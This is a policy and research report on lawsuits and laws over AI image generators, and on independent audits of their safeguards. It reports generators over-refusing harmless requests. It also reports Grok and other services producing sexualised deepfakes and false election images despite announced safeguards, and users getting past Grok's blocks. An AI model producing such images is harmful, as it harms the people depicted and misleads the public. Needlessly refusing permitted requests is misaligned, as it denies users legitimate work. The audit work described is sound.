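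Plaintiffs who want to make xAI pay for creating the pictures have to rely on older kinds of law. They also face Section 230, a 1996 statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. xAI can argue that users asked for the pictures and chose the victims. The plaintiffs can reply that Grok made the pictures, so xAI was not just hosting someone else's work. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger for an image generator, since the user supplied a sentence and a clothed photo, and xAI's model produced the nude body.

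The suits make different allegations about what the company did wrong:

- In a proposed class action from January 2026, the plaintiffs treat Grok partly as a defective product. They allege that xAI released it without safeguards that other companies used. To win on this theory, they would need to show that a safer design was practical and would have prevented their injuries.
- Baltimore relies on its consumer protection rules, which forbid businesses to mislead or mistreat the public. A city doesn't have to be the victim of a deepfake to bring such a case.
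- Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. If Virginia can prove its claim that xAI dropped safeguards to win users, the harm would be a result of the company's business strategy and not of a mistake.

These allegations are not findings against xAI. The lawsuits could still help show what loosens safeguards, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents through discovery. If Virginia's case reaches that stage, its lawyers could request messages in which managers discussed filters and user numbers. Those messages would be stronger evidence than the accounts of anonymous former employees.

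A class action also makes it easier to sue over small harms. Someone whose face appeared in one fake picture might not find a lawyer to take the case, while thousands of people suing together can. The company then has to account for losses it would otherwise never have paid. But the court must first agree that the cases are similar enough, which xAI can dispute by pointing out that each picture came from a different user and a different prompt.

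### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge to it

Minnesota went further than the federal government. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the first such ban in the country. The state Senate passed it unanimously, and all but one House member supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Victims can sue for damages, and the state can seek penalties of up to $500,000.

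AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that Minnesota's penalty applies to each violation, whereas an EU regulator assesses whether the company's safeguards were good enough. If Minnesota can fine a company for each picture that gets through, even an excellent filter would not fully protect it from fines.

If a wrongful refusal costs 5 cents and a missed image costs $500,000, then under the cost model, the company should block any edit with more than a one in ten million chance of producing a fake nude. No filter is that accurate, so the company might stop editing photos of people in Minnesota altogether. If the state caught only one missed image in 10,000, the average cost of a missed image would fall to $50, and the threshold would rise to a more manageable one in a thousand.

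xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, in two ways. One is that the law restricts speech because of its content. US courts normally uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The other is that the law is overbroad, meaning that it prohibits a lot of lawful speech along with the harmful kind. Minnesota replies that its law is narrowly tailored to curb non-consensual sexual imagery, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

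The case has gone back and forth without any court explaining whether xAI is right about free speech:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | The district court refuses an emergency order, because xAI waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law |
| 1 August | The law takes effect |
| 4 September | The same court refuses a preliminary injunction, citing xAI's delay and its failure to show irreparable harm |
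| 2 October | The 8th Circuit Court of Appeals puts the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons |

District Judge Donovan Frank wrote that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) says the ruling let officials fine technology companies while the case went on. The appeals court took that power away four weeks later.

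xAI's position is awkward. It told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. If they work well, the law asks for little that xAI doesn't already do, and it is hard to see how obeying it would cause irreparable harm. xAI's best answer is that no protection is perfect and that a single failure could cost half a million dollars. That is a good argument against large penalties for each image, but a much weaker one against requiring a filter.

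The free-speech argument is stronger for some pictures than for others. A ban on every nude drawing of a politician would threaten satire, but Minnesota's law covers realistic images of identifiable people. If judges think the law reaches too far, the state could make it easier to defend by adding exceptions like the EU's for non-realistic art and consent.

xAI has also begun suing users who, it alleges, got around Grok's technical blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent. This could deter others, and it puts some of the cost on the people who chose to do harm. It also helps xAI to present itself as another victim of these users. But suing people one at a time is slow, and the company can only sue someone it has caught and identified. If users can defeat the blocks often enough to justify a series of lawsuits, a regulator may also ask whether the blocks were adequate.

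### Did the law lead or follow?

These laws put pressure on different people, and only some of them require a generator to refuse anything:

| Law | What a company or user can be liable for | Does it directly require a generator to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Offering a system that foreseeably makes the images without adequate safeguards | Yes |
| Minnesota's law | Letting users create the images | Yes, but on hold since October 2026 |
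| UK Online Safety Act | Failing to reduce illegal content on services such as X | Not directly |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | Making or requesting them | No |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing the images, or failing to remove them in time | No |

The new laws mostly came after the product changes. xAI restricted Grok's edits of real people in January 2026, almost 11 months before the EU's ban applied. OpenAI banned sexual images years before any of these laws required it to, so the EU's ban probably changes little in ChatGPT beyond the records the company has to keep.

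Existing laws seem to have determined where xAI applied one of the limits it announced with X in January. The companies said they would use geoblocking to stop pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images were illegal. Embarrassment alone would not explain a filter that varies by country, because a fake made in the United States is as embarrassing as one made in Britain.

The timing also fits, though it can't show which government mattered. Within five days, two countries blocked Grok, Ofcom opened its investigation, and the new limits appeared. Apple was pressing xAI in the same month. The paywall of 8 January came before all three government actions, so the companies had already begun to back down under public pressure, and perhaps because they expected legal trouble.

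A company that obeys by geoblocking loses the least revenue, because it can keep its looser service wherever that is lawful. But geoblocking doesn't protect the people in the photos from users elsewhere. The EU's ban has the same limit, because it applies to systems available or used in the EU, so xAI could offer a stricter Grok there and a looser one elsewhere. A global change protects more people and is simpler to maintain, but the company loses every customer who wants what the strictest country forbids. OpenAI had little to lose from a global change because it already refused sexual images everywhere. Much of xAI's traffic reportedly comes from adult content, so it has a strong reason to vary its filters by country and challenge the laws in court.

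The law may be most useful for stopping companies from loosening their safeguards again. After the scandals of 2023 and 2024, some of the blocks disappeared once the publicity faded. A possible fine of 7% of turnover should remain a deterrent as long as regulators keep testing. It is too early to judge whether the EU's ban has this effect. Researchers could test this by sending Grok and a few small apps the same requests from inside and outside the EU every month for the next two years. If Grok became looser in the United States but stayed strict in Europe, the law would be the most likely reason.

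### Is the EU's standard too vague?

Alexandersson's main complaint is that the ban leaves more questions open than it settles. An image tool can hardly detect whether the person in a photo consented, and companies facing enormous fines would rather block too much than too little. He also worries that governments will later use the same filters to block other kinds of content, and that people will turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad.

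The worry about over-blocking is well founded, because companies can be punished under the ban for images they miss but not for refusing harmless requests. A company that doesn't know how good its filter must be will make it stricter to be safe. Words like "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently" encourage even more caution. They are especially hard on a small developer without lawyers, even though its maximum fine is lower. Google's refusal to animate a bronze lion in Europe shows how far regional restrictions can overshoot, whatever the reason for that block.

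The point about consent is weaker, since a general-purpose service can refuse to undress anyone. Only services that offer realistic nudes of real people have to collect consent, and it seems fair to expect them to do that work. Some people lose out, such as an adult who wants a nude picture of themselves from ChatGPT, but they can use a specialised service that checks for consent.

Supporters of a flexible standard can argue that more specific rules would work worse. If the EU had required every generator to let through less than 1% of forbidden images, the result would have depended on who wrote the test prompts. Images 2.0, for example, would have passed on OpenAI's April tests and failed on its September ones. A law that required particular techniques would become outdated even faster. If lawmakers had mandated Midjourney's method in 2023, companies might still be relying on lists of banned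 words like "arrested".

The Commission can make its standard more predictable while keeping it flexible. In its final guidelines, it could describe how to test a generator, using common sets of prompts that regulators update in secret, and state which results would normally count as adequate. It could also ask companies to report how many harmless edits their generators refuse. Otherwise, a regulator could mistake a generator that refuses every photo of a person for one with an excellent filter.

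## What independent tests show about strictness across services

Few outside testers measure both how often a service fulfills harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Most measure only the first, usually with a few dozen prompts, and usually for false news images. Their tests are still a useful check on the companies' claims, especially when testers send the same requests to several services.

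### False election and news images

An early comparison, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* (March 2024), tested 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The services produced images that could support false claims about a candidate or election fraud in 41% of tests. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65%. According to the report, the services were particularly weak at blocking disinformation about voting, while only some were weak at blocking disinformation about candidates. All but DreamStudio had specific policies against election disinformation, so the main problem was enforcement.

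NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run similar tests since 2024. Its analysts write prompts based on false claims that have already spread online and count how often a generator makes a picture that supports the claim. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro within two weeks of its release. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) covers candidates in the US midterms. Tremolada (2026), in *ChatGPT ha creato 33 false prime pagine su 36 richieste*, describes a test with fake newspaper front pages.

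| Date | Subject of the false claims | Service | False pictures made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Major news | Grok | 16 of 20 |
| 2024 | Major news | Midjourney | 9 of 20 |
| 2024 | Major news | DALL-E | 2 of 20 |
| December 2025 | Health, politics, the Middle East, brands, Russian influence operations | Nano Banana Pro | 30 of 30 |
| October 2026 | US midterm candidates | OpenAI's new generator | 80% |
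| December 2026 | European leaders | ChatGPT | 33 of 36 |

Only the 2024 results compare services on the same prompts. Twenty prompts are enough to show clearly that Grok was looser than DALL-E, but barely enough to show a difference between Grok and Midjourney. If the two had been equally strict, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 5% of the time.

Nano Banana Pro made every requested image on the first attempt, including all nine that involved public figures. Google's policy forbids using its tools to deceive people about elections or health, so its written rules were much stricter than its practice. But Chomnalez and Rubinson did not try the same prompts on a rival service, so their result can't show that Google was less strict than its competitors.

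In the December 2026 test, NewsGuard used 18 false claims, six each for Italy, Germany and France, and made each request in English and in the local language. None of the prompts named a newspaper, but all 33 fakes copied the identity of a real news outlet, and 16 carried the names of real journalists. A filter that checks only the prompt can't catch a newspaper's name that the user never typed, so OpenAI would have to catch it in the finished picture. OpenAI replied that its rules forbid deception and impersonation and that it acts when it finds violations.

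These rates measure how often a generator carries out a request. Tremolada points out that a different test would be needed to find out how many people would believe or share the pictures. Counting false claims online doesn't answer that question either. NewsGuard found 32 false midterm claims appearing 432 times across 12 platforms by 26 October, but they may not all have come from AI, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

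In 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok allowed anything, OpenAI's ChatGPT allowed about half of the people, and Sora, also from OpenAI, was highly restrictive. It isn't obvious which of the two OpenAI results was better, because a picture of a politician at a protest may be satire and may harm nobody.

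### The same prompts, six months apart

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, came closer to measuring change by testing six image generators in spring 2026 and running the same prompts again in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company.

That company was evidently OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes of election fraud in spring but consistently answered such prompts with cartoons in October. OpenAI had also closed a gap between two versions of ChatGPT. In spring, the faster version was laxer than the slower one when asked for a fake Homeland Security memo. By October, the faster one drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused.

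Two other services became looser. Meta AI made a picture of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Both changes are small, and the second concerns labelling rather than refusals, so they are weak evidence of a general loosening.

In the same month that the Brennan Center saw ChatGPT improve, NewsGuard got false pictures of midterm candidates from OpenAI's generator in 80% of cases. Both results can be right, because the Brennan Center's prompts were about scenes and documents that suggested election fraud, while NewsGuard's were about the candidates themselves. OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards for pictures suggesting fraud but not for pictures of candidates, which would fit its 2025 decision to allow public figures.

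### Sexualised edits

The Reuters test of January 2026 is still the clearest comparison of how services handle requests for sexualised edits. Grok carried out 82% of the requests, while its rivals refused identical ones. That difference is far too large to be chance. Gemini, however, carried out one of WIRED's prompts in March.

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, examined Grok from November 2025 to January 2026. Its testers used accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17 on the app, the website and X, with free and paid plans. They avoided tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know. Its report *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) gave Grok an "Unacceptable" risk rating.

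On 15 January, the day after X announced its new limits, the testers still found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes with a free account. Grok also made sexualised pictures in Kids Mode, a setting meant to protect younger users. Some pictures were sexualised even though the prompt hadn't asked for it. A prompt for a "CEO" produced men in suits, while one for a "secretary" produced women in revealing clothes.

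The assessment is good evidence that these failures happened, but it doesn't give a rate to compare with Reuters' 82%. The overall rating also covers erotic chat companions, mental health advice and conspiracy theories, so Grok could have received it even with a good image filter. Common Sense Media did not run the same tests on other chatbots for this assessment.

It did compare two versions of Grok, the app and the @Grok account on X. The account was looser about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, but other testers had found the app looser about nudity, so neither version was stricter on every topic.

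### Who refuses harmless requests most?

Cheng and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *OVERT*, published in May 2025. They began with harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse and had a language model turn most of them into image prompts, such as one for James Bond's driving record. The model then removed prompts that had become harmful. People checked a sample of the remaining prompts from each of nine categories and judged more than 92% of those prompts harmless. Finally, the researchers selected prompts that another AI model often refused.

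That last step makes the prompts much harder than ordinary requests, so a 50% refusal rate on *OVERT* doesn't mean that a service refuses half of its users' requests.

The researchers also rewrote the prompts into 1,785 harmful counterparts. They counted a response as safe if the service refused or if at least two of three AI judges rated the picture harmless. They tested most of the services on 1,800 harmless prompts, but tested ChatGPT on only 100 per category because they had to check its answers by hand.

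| Service | All harmless prompts refused | Individual privacy | Sexual content | Violence | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 88.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 14.5% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 7.5% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 19.5% |

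ChatGPT refused the largest number of harmless prompts overall, but Google's Imagen 3 refused the most about sexual content and FLUX1.1 Pro the most about violence. The researchers tested FLUX at its strictest setting, so customers using a looser one would probably see fewer refusals.

Three of the five services show a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. From Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3's API to ChatGPT, each service is safer than the last but refuses more harmless prompts. FLUX and Imagen each do worse than DALL-E 3's API on both measures. The overall averages give a rank correlation of 0.7 between safety and over-refusal, which falls to 0.4 without Stable Diffusion. With so few services, neither figure is precise, but the trade-off looks weaker than the researchers' own figure of 0.898 suggests.

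Some refusals did not improve safety. On illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of their harmful counterparts, and FLUX refused 72.5% and 58.4%, respectively. Filters that refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones are probably reacting more to alarming words than to what the picture would show.

These models are now old. In more recent tests of stereotypes and harmless photo edits, Google's services refused more requests than OpenAI's. Yet Google's Nano Banana Pro made an image for all 30 of NewsGuard's false claims. Google's generators appear strict about stereotypes but lenient about fake news, so calling them strict or lenient overall makes little sense.

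### Why the results don't form a time series

NewsGuard's figures for OpenAI rose from 10% in 2024 to 80% in October 2026 and 92% in December. They are not directly comparable, because the first test was about major news, the second about candidates and the third about front pages. A convincing front page also needs legible text, which OpenAI's generators rendered poorly before 2025. Part of the rise could therefore come from better models and different prompts rather than weaker safeguards.

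Services also change without telling anyone, and a test every six months could easily have missed Stability AI's brief election block in 2024.

Testers also define failure differently. When the Brennan Center asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, the generator drew the scene with ordinary mail. One tester might count that as a refusal and another as a failure. The failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made two images for each prompt and counted a failure if either was risky. If the two attempts were independent, a generator that fails half the time on single images would fail 75% of the time by that rule.

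A single "unsafe" rate can also hide differences between types of content. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt had similar average failure rates, 79.0% and 77.4%, but Stable Diffusion failed on 97.6% of the prompts for explicit pornography and PixArt on 20.8%. PixArt did worse on blood, failing on 91.2% of prompts compared with 67.6% for Stable Diffusion. The rise in the unsafe rate across open-weight models over the years also varied by type of content.

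The differences between hosted services also depend on the type of content. In *OVERT*, all four hosted services refused at least 98.5% of the harmful sexual prompts, but their refusal rates for harmful prompts about copyright ranged from 11.5% for FLUX to 72% for ChatGPT.

### What a repeated audit would need

A proper audit would send the same prompts to each service every month, with a harmless counterpart for each harmful one, and report the results separately by type of content. It would cover the app and the API, free and paid accounts, and several countries. The auditors should keep some prompts secret so that companies can't block them individually. They should also save every picture so that a new judge, human or AI, can rate old and new pictures by the same standard.

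Detecting small changes in a service's strictness would take far more prompts than most of these tests used. With about 40 requests per round, auditors can reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise in failures from 50% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, they would need almost 700 harmful prompts per round in each category they tracked.

At OpenAI's API prices, generating images for 1,400 requests, half of them harmless, would cost at most about $300. Paying people to judge the results would cost more. Auditors can test sexualised edits on photos of adults who have consented, but in most places they can't legally try to generate CSAM without authorisation. Companies would also have to promise not to ban the auditors' accounts.

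### Do the tests match the announcements?

The test results fit fairly well with OpenAI's announcement in March 2025 that it was loosening its rules on public figures. DALL-E made few of the false news pictures in 2024, and ChatGPT later allowed images of about half of the people in the Tow Center's test. That is still stricter than would be expected under an opt-out rule, unless many of those people had opted out or OpenAI treats protests as sensitive.

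OpenAI never announced that it would allow deceptive news images. Its own adversarial tests of Images 2.5 found that about 1% of results broke its rules, which is hard to reconcile with 33 fake front pages from 36 requests. Most likely, OpenAI's test prompts included few requests of this kind, or its graders didn't count such pictures as violations.

Services do not always enforce the restrictions they announce. X and xAI reduced sexualised images on X in January 2026, but testers could still get such images from Grok after the companies said they had blocked them. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril reports that two of the largest providers of image generators were not following their recently announced safeguards before the 2024 European elections. NewsGuard confirmed in August 2024 that Midjourney was keeping a narrower promise to block requests for pictures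 of Biden and Trump.

This difference makes sense even if every company is honest. A company can loosen a rule by switching off a block, and users will notice the same day. It has to recognise requests that people can word in many different ways to tighten one, so a sincere announcement may still describe a filter that doesn't work well.
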